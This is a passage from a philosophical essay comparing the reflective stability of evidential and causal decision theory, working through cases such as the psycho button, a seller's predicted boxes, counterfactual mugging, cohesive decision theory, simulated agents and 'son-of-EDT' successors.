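Meacham applies this to evidential reasoners too, but he assumes that Eve treats each of her choices as no evidence about the others. If she instead thought that she would decide the same way every time, as John and Beauty do, an evidential Eve would compare accepting every piece with accepting none, and would refuse the first one. She would still give up almost 1 in value to bind herself to eat most of the apple and then stop, but she would stay in Eden without binding. The resemblance between their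 choices doesn't help causal reasoners in this way, so if this case separates the theories at all, it favors the evidential one.

### Johnny's button

A causal reasoner can also turn against a choice as soon as she has made it. Arntzenius illustrates this with a version of Egan's Psycho Button, in which Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing it is worth 10 to him if he is not a psychopath and −100 if he is, because then he will die too. Not pressing it is worth 0. He thinks there is a 1% chance that he is a psychopath, but a 90% chance given that he presses the button and zero chance given that he doesn't.

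Pressing the button wouldn't make him a psychopath, so a causal reasoner uses the unconditional probability. The causal value of pressing is:

Before he decides: 0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9

Once he is sure he will press: 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 10 = −89

The paper prints the second figure as −80, which seems to be a slip. Johnny decides to press the button because 8.9 is more than 0, but that decision convinces him that he shouldn't. If he instead decides not to press it, he becomes sure that he isn't a psychopath, and pressing is then worth 10. He therefore regrets either decision before he acts on it.

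For an evidential reasoner, pressing is worth −89 and not pressing is worth 0 from the start, so he doesn't press. According to a note in Arntzenius's paper, he is safe from regret only if he learns nothing from his decision except what he will do, he updates by conditionalization, and the probability that he is a psychopath given that he presses is still defined when he is certain that he won't. An evidentialist who uses the tickle defense gives up the first condition, since the defense assumes that an agent learns other relevant things about herself as she deliberates.

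Joyce replies that only the value at the end of deliberation counts. A rational agent maximizes causal value given all her evidence about what her acts would cause. Johnny's growing inclination to press the button is evidence about himself that the figure of 8.9 leaves out. Pressing looks worse as he leans toward it, because he becomes more confident that he is a psychopath, and it looks better again as he leans away. He should keep deliberating until these changes stop.

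If Johnny assigns probability p to being a psychopath, pressing has a causal value of 10 − 110p, which is zero when p is 1/11. His probability of being a psychopath is 90% if he presses and zero if he doesn't, so his probability of pressing is then (1/11) / 0.9, or about 10%. The two acts are now equally good, and Joyce permits either. Johnny can still foresee that he will regret whichever act he chooses once he is sure he is choosing it. Joyce accepts this but denies that it makes the choice irrational.

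Arntzenius also wants Johnny to deliberate until his probabilities settle, although his figures for the stopping point are slightly off. He calls the result a mixed decision. He tentatively takes this to be the state of having certain probabilities for one's own acts when deliberation ends, rather than a decision to toss a coin or use some other chance device. Decision theory would then evaluate those probabilities and no longer determine which acts are rational, which Arntzenius admits is odd. *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* (Plommer 2015) objects that in many of these cases the proposal depends on an incorrect way of calculating expected utilities, and tentatively prefers Joyce's proposal.

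Other philosophers, including Ahmed, who is himself an evidentialist, deny that the button case is a good reason to abandon or modify causal decision theory. In *Push the Button* (2012), Ahmed argues that if pressing is wrong, preferences must be intransitive in another case, which he finds untenable. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* (2021) argues that a causalist can give good reasons for following the theory even when a decision is extremely unstable. Bales (2020) defends causal decision theory by combining a view about which options a decision theory should evaluate with a popular account of intentions.

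These defenses concern whether Johnny chooses rationally once he has the button. He may still prefer not to have it. Suppose he knows today that tomorrow he will deliberate as Joyce recommends, and that there is a 10/99 chance that he will then press the button. If he presses it, he is 90% likely to be a psychopath, so he expects 10/99 × (−89), or about −9, from tomorrow's choice. He would give up as much as 9 today to have someone take the button away. Joyce's reply accommodates the choice within causal decision theory, but it leaves the agent reflectively unstable.

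A causal reasoner can also behave strangely when he has several chances to change his mind. In Meacham's version of the choice between Damascus and Aleppo, the man starts halfway between the cities, tired and thirsty. Each is an hour's walk away, and jackals will eat him if he is still in the desert when night falls in five hours. A causal reasoner sets out for Aleppo, becomes more confident that he will end up there, infers that Death is there, and turns back towards Damascus until the same thing happens in the other direction. He wanders for four hours and then has to go to whichever city is nearer. Meacham adds a chance that each step will lead to further involuntary ones, so that a few steps towards Aleppo should make the man more confident of arriving there even if he can foresee wanting to turn around. At the outset, he would gladly bind himself to walk to either city. An evidential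 reasoner, who thinks his chance of survival is the same in both, picks one and goes.

### A seller with two boxes

Johnny can say that his problem is unusual and that nobody is taking advantage of it. Oesterheld and Conitzer show how someone could make money from the same kind of instability. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Her predictions are 75% accurate. The buyer knows all this, and he can't toss a coin or otherwise make his choice unpredictable to her.

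Whichever box he buys has only a 25% chance of containing the money. His expected return is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, so an evidential reasoner buys nothing.

A causal reasoner works out how likely each box is to contain the money without supposing that he buys it. Let p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that the seller predicted he would buy the first box or the second, and p₀ his probability that she predicted he would buy neither. Then:

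P(money in first box) = p₀ + p₂

P(money in second box) = p₀ + p₁

These probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one is 1/2 or more. Buying that box has a causal value of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so he buys it. As soon as he has paid, he agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

This differs from the ordinary Newcomb's problem, in which a two-boxer gets less than he might have but loses nothing. Here the causal reasoner could keep his dollar by walking away. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that other people therefore have an incentive to put causal reasoners in such situations, whereas few people will ever meet Newcomb's predictor.

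Adding an earlier choice turns the expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer can't commit on Monday to what he will choose on Tuesday, but he knows that he will buy a box and that it will probably be empty. He therefore expects to lose 25 cents if he doesn't pay, so he pays the 20 cents. He could have kept all his money by refusing both offers. The seller doesn't need to know more than he does, because someone else could make the prediction, fill the boxes and hand them to her closed.

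No prediction takes place between Monday and Tuesday, and the buyer learns nothing new about the boxes. What changes is how he values the purchase. On Tuesday it is his present act, so he calculates its causal value using P(K), the unconditional probability of what the boxes contain. On Monday it is just a future event that he has to forecast. If A stands for what he might do on Tuesday, the value on Monday of letting Tuesday come is:

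Σ P(A) × [Σ P(K | A) × v(A, K)]

The expression in brackets is the news value of A. A causal reasoner looking ahead to his own choice therefore values it as an evidential reasoner would.

If a causal reasoner is sure what he will do, P(K | A) for that act equals P(K), and the disagreement disappears. Casey is content to take both boxes once Newcomb's predictor has finished because she can be certain that she will take both, and doing so still looks best. The buyer can't be certain which box he will choose, because if he were, the other one would look better. His reflective instability comes from the kind of decision instability Johnny has.

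An informal forum post, *Dutch-Booking CDT*, argues more generally that a bookmaker can exploit causal reasoners when the payoff they think an act would cause differs from the payoff they expect given that they perform it. The post does not specify exactly which decision problems allow this.

Binding would have solved Eva's problem completely, but it helps the buyer less. Suppose he could commit on Monday to any choice on Tuesday, and the seller was equally good at predicting people who do this. He would still think at least one box was worth 50 cents more than its price, so he would commit to buying it. This would save him the 20 cents, but he would still lose an average of 25 cents on the box. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a modified causal theory in which agents follow the policy they would have committed to, and find that it avoids the certain loss but not the expected one.

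Small details also matter a great deal under the modified theory. In one of the paper's examples, an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's boxes on Saturday. If she follows the policy she would have committed to before her first decision, she takes one box, because on Thursday she could still have influenced the scan. Without the peppermint decision, her first decision would come after the scan, and she would take both boxes.

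### Ways out for the buyer

The buyer always chooses one of the two boxes, so a random guess is right half the time, and with any advantage over chance the seller can adjust the prize to make a profit. If she is right 55% of the time, for example, any prize between $2 and about $2.22 will do. So the seller could succeed even if, as a causalist might say, nobody can predict a causal reasoner very well. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a computer program that plays rock-paper-scissors by looking for patterns in people's moves. It had reportedly won 61% more often than it had lost in about 2.2 million rounds. A causal reasoner that was a deterministic computer program would be even easier to predict than a person, since anyone with its source code could predict it perfectly.

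Giving the buyer a coin would help only if he used it. Under causal decision theory, tossing it is never better than taking the box he prefers, and if he has no preference he may still choose predictably. The seller could also watch him and empty both boxes if he randomizes. Requiring his choice to be ratifiable doesn't help, because without a coin none of his options is ratifiable. For instance, if he is sure that he will buy nothing, both boxes are probably full and he should buy one. Meacham objects to any appeal to a coin in unstable cases, because someone who has a coin that Death can't predict faces a different and much easier problem than the man in the original story. Wells won't accept a proxy as a defence of Eva's theory for the same reason.

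A more promising modification lets the buyer have several probability distributions at once. On one, the first box is probably empty, and on another, the second box is. If he judges each purchase by the distribution on which it does worst, he buys nothing. He can still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, since this gives him an extra $1,000 on every distribution. This suggests that a causalist might not have to become a one-boxer to escape what Oesterheld and Conitzer regard as a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox causal decision theory.

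### Comparing the failures

The best argument that evidential reasoners are less stable compares what each kind of reasoner pays for. Casey pays to bind herself before a prediction in order to get a more favorable one. She would be just as happy to deceive the predictor and then take both boxes, so she objects only to how the predictor will respond to her choice, not to the choice itself. The homeowner, John and Eva pay to prevent choices that nobody will respond to. Casey refuses to pay the letter-writer, keeps her dollar in the cell, and looks at Eva's light for free, without binding herself in any of these cases. Evidential reasoners can also turn against their earlier plans when they get accurate information about things they can't affect, and an agent can hardly avoid acquiring information.

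An evidentialist can object that this argument judges binding by its effects. By her own standard, Eva also gains from paying, since her expected wealth is higher given that she pays. The argument does show that causal reasoners usually have a causal explanation for wanting to bind themselves. But the buyer can't give this explanation, because he or she pays on Monday, after the seller has filled the boxes.

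His case is the best argument that causal reasoners are less stable. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider his change of mind much worse than the changes in the table, partly because it guarantees a loss and partly because nothing happens between Monday and Tuesday to justify it. An evidential reasoner who knows she will still be one on Tuesday keeps her 20 cents and then buys nothing. She also has no trouble with Johnny's button or the road to Damascus.

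Evidential and causal reasoners can both face a certain loss, as Conitzer's own bets against Beauty show for the evidential reasoner. Both can also pay to avoid their own later choices, as Eva does. The remaining difference is that Eva will see a light before she makes the choice she is trying to avoid, whereas the buyer will see nothing. That difference is real, but it seems smaller than Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest. New information usually excuses a change of mind because one couldn't tell beforehand which choice it would favor. But Eva knows that she will buy the box whether the light is on or off, so she could have taken the light into account in advance, just as the buyer could have taken into account that Tuesday was coming.

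Neither theory is stable in every case where the other is, so neither is strictly more stable. Only evidential reasoners are stable in opaque Newcomb and with the seller's boxes, and only causal reasoners are stable in XOR blackmail and Newcomb Coin Toss. Both want to bind themselves in the desert and before transparent Newcomb. Which theory is unstable more often depends on the world an agent lives in. A causal reasoner will have more trouble among people who try to guess which of two things she will choose and profit if they are right. An evidential reasoner will have more trouble if the information she receives depends on predictions about how she will respond to it.

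Each side can also define stability in a way that favors its own theory. Weak Desire Reflection prohibits only foreseeable changes in value that come from learning evidence, so the homeowner violates it but the buyer, whose valuation changes without his learning anything, does not. The reverse is true of a principle that prohibits only foreseeable changes that occur without learning. Causalists who rely on the first principle and evidentialists who rely on the second each need to explain why theirs matters more. Anyone who thinks an agent shouldn't have to pay to protect herself from her own later choices, whatever the reason her values change, has an objection to both theories.

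## What an evidential reasoner would bind itself to

Eva, John and the homeowner would all bind themselves if they could. They could avoid the cost of binding, and the need for an enforcer, by always acting as they would have bound themselves to act. An agent who did this would no longer follow evidential decision theory as defined so far, because she would sometimes choose an act with a lower news value than another available act.

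### Choosing the whole policy at the start

The simplest rule of this kind applies news value to policies instead of acts. Before she observes anything, the agent works out the news value of every policy:

News value of policy π = Σ P(I | π) × D(π & I)

As before, I stands for the possible observations, and D(π & I) is the value of following π and observing I. She picks the policy with the highest total, makes her observation, and does what the policy says. Forum writers call such an agent "updateless" because she doesn't re-evaluate her policy after the observation, though she still uses it to determine which part of the policy applies.

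With the figures used earlier, this agent takes one box in transparent Newcomb, where that policy is worth $900,000 and taking both is worth $101,000. She refuses to pay when she gets the termite letter, because a policy of refusing costs her $10,000 on average and a policy of paying costs $10,990. In both cases she already expects to follow the policy she ranks highest, so she would pay nothing to bind herself and is reflectively stable by her own standard.

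In both cases she does better than an ordinary evidential reasoner by her initial standards, but this doesn't make her a causal reasoner. Suppose a different letter-writer puts termites in the house of anyone he predicts won't pay him $1,000, leaves everyone else's house alone, and then sends everyone a letter explaining this. If his predictions are perfect, a policy of paying costs $1,000 and a policy of refusing costs $1,000,000, so the updateless agent pays. A causal reasoner who has had no chance to bind herself refuses, because by the time she reads the letter her house is already either infested or safe. The updateless agent pays this letter-writer because her policy is evidence about whether she has termites, whereas in XOR blackmail it is evidence only about whether a letter will come.

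The updateless agent's stability has a drawback, which is easiest to see in counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $1,000. If it lands heads, he gives her $1,000,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid him on tails. With a perfect predictor, the policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 before the toss. Now suppose the coin has landed tails, and the agent knows she can no longer get the million. An evidential or causal reasoner keeps the $1,000, but the updateless agent hands it over and gets nothing.

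### Cohesive decision theory

Meacham develops a theory of this kind, which he calls cohesive decision theory. It evaluates comprehensive strategies, which say what to do in every decision problem an agent could face. If S is such a strategy, its value is:

Cohesive value of S = Σ initial probability of w given S × initial utility of w

The sum is over all possible worlds w. The agent should perform whichever act the best strategy assigns to her present situation. This is the evidential version, but Meacham also allows a causal one, which replaces the probability of w given S with a probability that reflects what following S would bring about.

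Cohesive decision theory resembles resolute choice, since it leads the agent to act as if she were keeping to a plan. But a resolute chooser must have made the plan, while an agent who follows cohesive decision theory need not have planned, foreseen or committed herself to anything. She could face transparent Newcomb without warning and still take one box, because she would have bound herself to do so if she had thought of it and been able to.

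Meacham argues that relying on initial probabilities doesn't throw away what she has learned, because her current probabilities are part of the decision problem she now faces, and a strategy can assign different acts to different problems. The woman outside the bar can have a strategy of going in if she sees her friends' car, and to carry out that strategy she will need to look for the car. What she has learned determines which act her strategy selects, but it doesn't affect which strategy is best.

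A critic can still ask why she should do what looked reasonable then instead of what looks reasonable now. Meacham thinks this is hard to turn into an argument. If "reasonable" means whatever standard decision theory recommends, the critic is assuming that standard theory is right. If it means whatever cohesive decision theory recommends, then taking one box is reasonable now. He holds that we should judge the theory by whether its recommendations are intuitively correct.

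Some of them aren't, as he acknowledges. Cohesive decision theory tells the woman to go into the bar even when she believes she will probably drink, because it evaluates each strategy on the assumption that she will carry it out. A sophisticated chooser takes her likely failure into account and goes home. Cohesive decision theory therefore seems suited only to agents who can count on following it.

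The theory is also incomplete until it specifies which probabilities are the initial ones. They could be the first the agent ever had, but Meacham finds this arbitrary. He prefers "ur-priors", the probabilities she ought to have if she had no evidence at all, and mentions a third possibility, the initial probabilities of an ideal subject in her position. Which probabilities the theory uses can change what it recommends. If the agent has always known what Newcomb's boxes hold, her first probabilities make taking both the better strategy, because she never thought her choice indicated anything about the contents. Ur-priors leave the contents open, so they recommend taking one box, even if she has always known it to be empty.

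### Whether to act as if one had forgotten

Parfit's stranded man provides the best case for the updateless agent. Before the driver arrives, the man would willingly put on a device that would injure him if he reached town and didn't pay. Paying would then be in his interest on any theory, so he would pay, and the driver would take him. But if he would wear such a device to make himself pay, it seems simpler just to pay. He may not have a device, and an agent who can keep commitments without one will be rescued more often.

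Everyone in this dispute agrees that the man is better off being someone who will pay, and that he should bind himself if he can. I think they disagree about more than whether to call the payment rational. A man who has reached town without binding himself still has to decide whether to hand over the money, and the theories differ on whether he should.

The main argument against paying is a principle that the philosopher William MacAskill calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, when you are certain what each of your options will yield, you should take the one that yields most. The updateless agent violates it whenever she pays after tails or leaves $1,000 behind in transparent Newcomb. Her losses can be far worse. Suppose an invader will attack only if he predicts that she won't respond by destroying the whole world, herself included. Responding may well be the best policy to have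 in advance. But if the invader attacks anyway, following that policy means destroying the world to deter an attack that has already happened.

An evidential reasoner is in a weak position to use Guaranteed Payoffs against the updateless agent. A friend who can see inside Newcomb's opaque box knows what each option will yield, so under Guaranteed Payoffs he should recommend taking both boxes whatever he sees. The evidential reasoner knows this and still takes one box. She can reply that the principle applies only to someone who has the information herself, and she doesn't have it. That reply is consistent, but it is also the source of her instability, because her preference will reverse as soon as she looks inside the box.

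A harder problem for the updateless agent is how much to forget. In the coin case the answer seems obvious, since she could have considered the offer before the toss. But suppose the predictor uses a distant digit of π instead of a coin, and asks for $1,000 if the digit is odd. Someone who learned that digit at school has never known about the offer without also knowing the digit. To find the best policy, she must reason as if she knew about the offer but not the digit, a position that neither she nor anyone else may ever have been in.

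Going back to a real earlier standpoint has its own difficulties. As a child she did not know the digit, but she may also have had many false beliefs, and she has no obvious reason to let these govern what she does now. If she goes back further, to a standpoint with no evidence, it is unclear what policy she should choose. The stranded man could conclude that his best policy is to pay the driver, or, if a policy of refusing lifts would have discouraged him from going into the desert, that it is to refuse. Guaranteed Payoffs would at least have ruled out acts that are certain to be worse than an alternative, but the updateless agent has given it up.

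This doesn't affect the calculations for transparent Newcomb and the letter, where a suitable standpoint is easy to describe and the agent may well have occupied it. But "choose the policy with the highest news value before observing anything" isn't yet a complete decision theory, because in unfamiliar cases someone must first decide what counts as "before".

### An agent who may be a simulation

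Some evidentialists hope to get the same results without asking the agent to ignore anything she knows. Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, starts from the idea that a predictor might work by simulating the agent. To predict the agent well, the simulation must be unable to tell that it is a simulation, so the real agent can't tell that she is real. Treutlein argues that this self-locating uncertainty makes her reasoning "more updateless", because she doesn't yet know her exact position in the problem.

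In transparent Newcomb, suppose the predictor runs one perfect simulation of the agent looking at a full box. It fills the real box if the simulated agent takes one box and leaves it empty if she takes both. Assume that real and simulated agents care only about how much money the real one gets. An agent who sees a full box then compares two possibilities:

- If she takes one box, so does her counterpart, and the real agent gets $1,000,000.
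- If she takes both, the real box is empty. She must therefore be the simulation, and the real agent will get only the $1,000.

An evidential reasoner therefore takes one box. A causal reasoner can do the same. If she is the predictor's simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to fill the real box, which adds at least $999,000. If she is real, taking one box costs her $1,000. So she takes one box if she thinks the chance that she is the simulation is above 0.1%. *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem* makes a similar argument about a predictor who simulates the agent twice, once with a full box and once with an empty one. Two of the three choosers are simulations, so the post gives the agent a 2/3 chance of being a simulation.

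The result depends on whether the predictor simulates a full box or an empty one, as the same post explains. A predictor who simulates only a full box can't distinguish someone who always takes one box from someone who takes one box only when it is full. He does worse if he simulates only an empty box. An agent who sees an empty box will take it alone, since she may be the simulation and this would get the real box filled. If she sees a full box, she knows she is real, so she takes both and leaves with $1,001,000. The argument therefore recommends taking one box from a full display only if the predictor simulates that display.

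### Simulating the homeowner

The argument is less reliable in XOR blackmail. Suppose the letter-writer shows the letter to a simulated homeowner, whether or not the real house has termites, and then decides whether to send it to the real homeowner. A homeowner reading the letter may be the simulation, in which case the letter is not evidence of anything. She must then work out how likely termites are.

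Suppose there are 100 houses, one of which has termites, and each has a real and a simulated homeowner. If all the homeowners would pay, the simulated homeowner of the infested house reads a letter but the real one doesn't, while both homeowners of each clean house read one. That makes 199 readers, one of them from the infested house. If all the homeowners would refuse, both homeowners of the infested house read a letter, but only the simulated homeowner of each clean house does. That makes 101 readers, two of them from the infested house. If a homeowner reading the letter treats herself as equally likely to be any of the readers, her probability of having termites is about 0.5% given that she pays and 2% given that she refuses.

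This is how a thirder reasons about Sleeping Beauty. A halfer would say that somebody reads the letter in every case, so reading it tells her nothing, and the chance of termites is still 1% whatever she does. The real homeowner's expected losses are:

| | Pay | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| She is certain that she is real | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| One simulation, thirder | $6,020 | $19,802 |
| One simulation, halfer | $10,990 | $10,000 |

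The halfer gets the same figures the homeowner had before any letter came, and refuses. The thirder still pays. She double counts, as Beauty does, because paying changes both the number of readers in each kind of house and what happens to the money. More simulations would push her towards refusing, because the real reader would be a smaller share of all readers. At these prices, she refuses only if the letter-writer runs at least 20 simulations that all read the letter and decide alike.

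The original version with the stock trader, which Treutlein's title refers to, has a different result because the payment is so large. With a single simulation, a thirder expects to lose about $100.1 million if it pays and $1.2 million if it refuses, so an evidential reasoner refuses whichever way it counts. Whether simulation stops an evidential reasoner from paying when it gets a letter therefore depends on the amounts of money involved and on a disputed question about self-locating belief. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* defends combining evidential decision theory with the kind of updating that leads the homeowner to pay.

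The argument also depends on assumptions about the predictor and the agent. The predictor has to simulate the agent in enough detail that the simulation could wonder whether she is real. If he relies instead on her genes, her past behavior or a general knowledge of psychology, she has no reason to think she might be a simulation. A causal reasoner must also care about the real agent's money if she is the simulation. Suppose instead that each agent cares only about herself, and that the simulation ends once the prediction is made. A causal reasoner who sees a full box then takes both, since she gains $1,000 if she is real and loses nothing if she is the simulation. An evidential reasoner still takes one box, because if she takes both, she must be the simulation and gets nothing, but if she takes one, she may be the real agent and get $1,000,000.

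Even where these conditions hold, the argument covers only some of the cases in which evidential reasoners want to bind themselves. John and Beauty still have their reasons for wanting to do so, because nobody simulates John and nobody needs to predict Beauty to sell her losing bets.

### Son-of-EDT

In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden argues that someone following evidential decision theory (EDT) who could rewrite her own decision procedure would not turn herself into an updateless agent, which follows the policy that looks best from the start. He calls the successor she would choose "son-of-EDT".

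Alice and Bob are each choosing a successor to play a game in which each successor can pay $1 to send the other side $10. Each parent can deploy either a program that never pays or an updateless evidential agent that uses its parent's probabilities. Alice thinks that two updateless agents would almost certainly choose alike, and that there is a 50% chance Bob will deploy an updateless agent. But she and Bob are not similar, so her choice of successor is no evidence about which successor he will choose or about what any successor will do.

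If Alice deploys the updateless agent, it will treat its own paying as evidence that an updateless agent on Bob's side would pay too. It pays because the expected value of paying is −$1 + 0.5 × $10 = $4, while the expected value of not paying is about zero, since its counterpart would then refuse as well.

Alice, however, expects Bob's side to send her 0.5 × $10 = $5 on average, and her choice of successor gives her no evidence that would change this estimate. Deploying the updateless agent is therefore worth $4 to her, and deploying the program that never pays is worth $5, so she deploys the program. If Bob does the same, both get nothing, although two updateless successors would have earned $9 each.

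The two calculations use the same probabilities but concern different acts. The updateless agent considers how things would stand if it paid, while Alice considers how they would stand if she deployed an agent that pays. In transparent Newcomb this difference doesn't matter, as long as the predictor is equally good at predicting people who bind themselves, because binding oneself to take one box and being someone who takes one box are equally good evidence of a full box. Here, paying and deploying an agent that pays are evidence of different things. An evidential reasoner judges binding by the news value of the act of binding, which can differ from the news value of the policy she would be bound to.

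Now suppose that Alice and Bob are similar, and that Bob is 50 percentage points more likely to deploy a successor that pays if Alice does so. Deploying one costs her $1 and raises what she expects to receive by 0.5 × $10 = $5, so she does it. Her successor should pay even if it later learns or changes so much that its own choice is no longer evidence about anyone else's. Alice expects the extra $5 because she chose to deploy a successor that would pay, and one that would stop paying in that situation doesn't meet that description.

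This explains why, in Finnveden's view, son-of-EDT acts on its parent's correlations and not its own. It benefits the agents with whom its parent was correlated when she created it. If it later becomes correlated with someone new, its parent has no reason to want it to spend money on that person. Like the causal reasoner, whose commitments depended on when a prediction took place, an evidential reasoner makes her successor's treatment of others depend on when she created it.

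### What the successor still wants to learn

The parent of such an agent may have been unsure who was correlated with her, and Finnveden argues that she would want her successor to find out, even though the correlations that matter are already fixed. Suppose Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to send the other $3. They think it equally likely that each one's choice shifts the other's chance of paying by 50 percentage points or by 10. Paying is worth −$1 + 0.5 × $3 = $0.50 at 50 points and −$0.70 at 10 points. Paying without finding out which is true is therefore worth −$0.10 on average, whereas finding out first and paying only if the shift is 50 points is worth $0.25 on average, minus the cost of finding out. In symmetrical cases like this, an evidential reasoner will buy the information if it is cheap enough.

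Finnveden reaches a stranger result when the correlations are not mutual. Each of three people can pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Alice's choice is evidence about what Bob will do, Bob's is evidence about Carol, and Carol's is evidence about Alice, but none of this holds in reverse. Each correlation again shifts the chance of the corresponding choice by 50 percentage points. If Alice sends money to Bob, this suggests that Bob will send money to Carol, which doesn't benefit Alice. If she sends money to Carol, this suggests that Bob will send money to her. So she helps Carol, the person whose choice is evidence about hers, and expects a net gain of $0.50.

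Now suppose that each link is equally likely to be perfect or absent, and that for 10 cents anyone can learn which is true of one link. Alice considers three policies, and assumes that if she influences Bob at all he will follow the corresponding one:

| Alice's policy | Expected cost | Expected receipts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send money to Carol without checking | $1.00 | $1.50 | $0.50 |
| Check whether her choice is evidence about Bob's, and send money only if it is | $0.60 | $0.75 | $0.15 |
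| Check whether Carol's choice is evidence about hers, and send money only if it is | $0.60 | $1.50 | $0.90 |

Alice should not check whether she influences Bob, because he would then check whether he influences Carol, and half the time he would find that he doesn't and keep his money. If she instead checks whether Carol influences her, Bob will check whether Alice influences him. He will find that influence whenever it exists, so she loses nothing she could have had. She should therefore want to know who can influence her, and needn't care whom she can influence. Finnveden finds this puzzling, since it almost suggests settling one's influence on others by first instinct and never thinking about it again.

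The successor must ignore some kinds of evidence. If it takes Alice's actual choice into account, Carol's choice can no longer change the probability of Alice's, and the successor will seem to have no reason to help Carol. Finnveden thinks the successor can safely use anything that isn't a causal consequence of Alice's own choice. Such evidence may show that Carol's influence is larger or smaller than Alice thought, but it doesn't change the average influence she expects.

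That result depends on what he calls the "no prediction" assumption, under which one agent's act is no evidence about anything another agent observes, except the other agent's own choice and its consequences. Agents can then cooperate because they think alike, but not because one foresees what the other will do. The assumption makes P(I | A) equal to P(I) in the gap formula, and the gap disappears for the same reason as in the umbrella case.

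The assumption excludes Newcomb's predictor and the letter-writer. It also matters to the first example. Finnveden thinks Alice would do much better to deploy the updateless agent if each successor could see which program the other side had deployed. His analysis is therefore consistent with what an evidential reasoner would bind herself to in transparent Newcomb, but it shows that no single policy-choosing successor suits her in every environment.

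His analysis also shows that an evidential reasoner can have reason to avoid information even when nobody is predicting her. Suppose Alice and Bob make correlated decisions, and each has a 50% chance of becoming powerful. Both may gain from an arrangement under which whoever becomes powerful helps the other. Once Alice learns that she is the powerful one, she has nothing left to gain from the arrangement. If she can't bind herself to it beforehand, she may prefer not to learn whether she is powerful.

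### Blaming the theory or the circumstances

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne would say that none of this counts against evidential decision theory. On their view, which Meacham calls the Binding Principle, a counterintuitive result that arises only for agents who can't bind themselves is no mark against a theory. It only shows how useful it is to be able to bind oneself. The principle needs a restriction, which Meacham credits to Elga. Otherwise it would excuse a theory on which people should maximize expected utility when they can bind themselves and minimize it when they can't.

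The Binding Principle would help evidential decision theory more than causal decision theory. An evidential reasoner ends up poor in transparent Newcomb, and loses money betting on the Red Sox, only if she can't bind herself beforehand. A causal reasoner whose choice was predicted before her birth takes both boxes whether or not she can bind herself. As Meacham points out, evidentialists who accept the principle could therefore dismiss the cases in which their theory leaves people poorer, and still object that causal decision theory leaves people poorer in other cases. Causalists would also benefit in some cases, since the man going back and forth between Damascus and Aleppo would bind himself if he could.

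A view of this kind gets some support from what Schwarz describes as standard lore, that it is sometimes better to be irrational. In his example, Donald has committed an indiscretion and Stormy considers blackmailing him. Exposing her blackmail would also reveal his indiscretion, so a rational Donald pays, and Stormy, who knows this, blackmails him. If she knew he was irrational enough to expose her anyway, she would leave him alone. Donald has reason to wish he were that kind of person, but it doesn't follow that he is wrong to pay.

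Meacham rejects the Binding Principle. He holds, as Wells does about the proxy, that a theory's good advice to an agent with more options can't excuse its bad advice to an agent who lacks those options. He would excuse the theory if no rival could avoid the bad result without binding, but cohesive decision theory can. He concludes that wanting to bind oneself counts against standard evidential and causal theories, though perhaps not decisively.

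His argument is no stronger than the alternative he offers. In transparent Newcomb, any theory that makes its followers rich must require them to leave $1,000 in plain view. Someone who accepts Guaranteed Payoffs will think that no acceptable theory requires this, and can blame the evidential reasoner's poverty on her circumstances. That excuse doesn't work for the termite letter or Newcomb Coin Toss, because a causal reasoner refuses to pay the letter-writer and takes Eva's box for free without binding herself or ever choosing an option that she knows will yield less than another.
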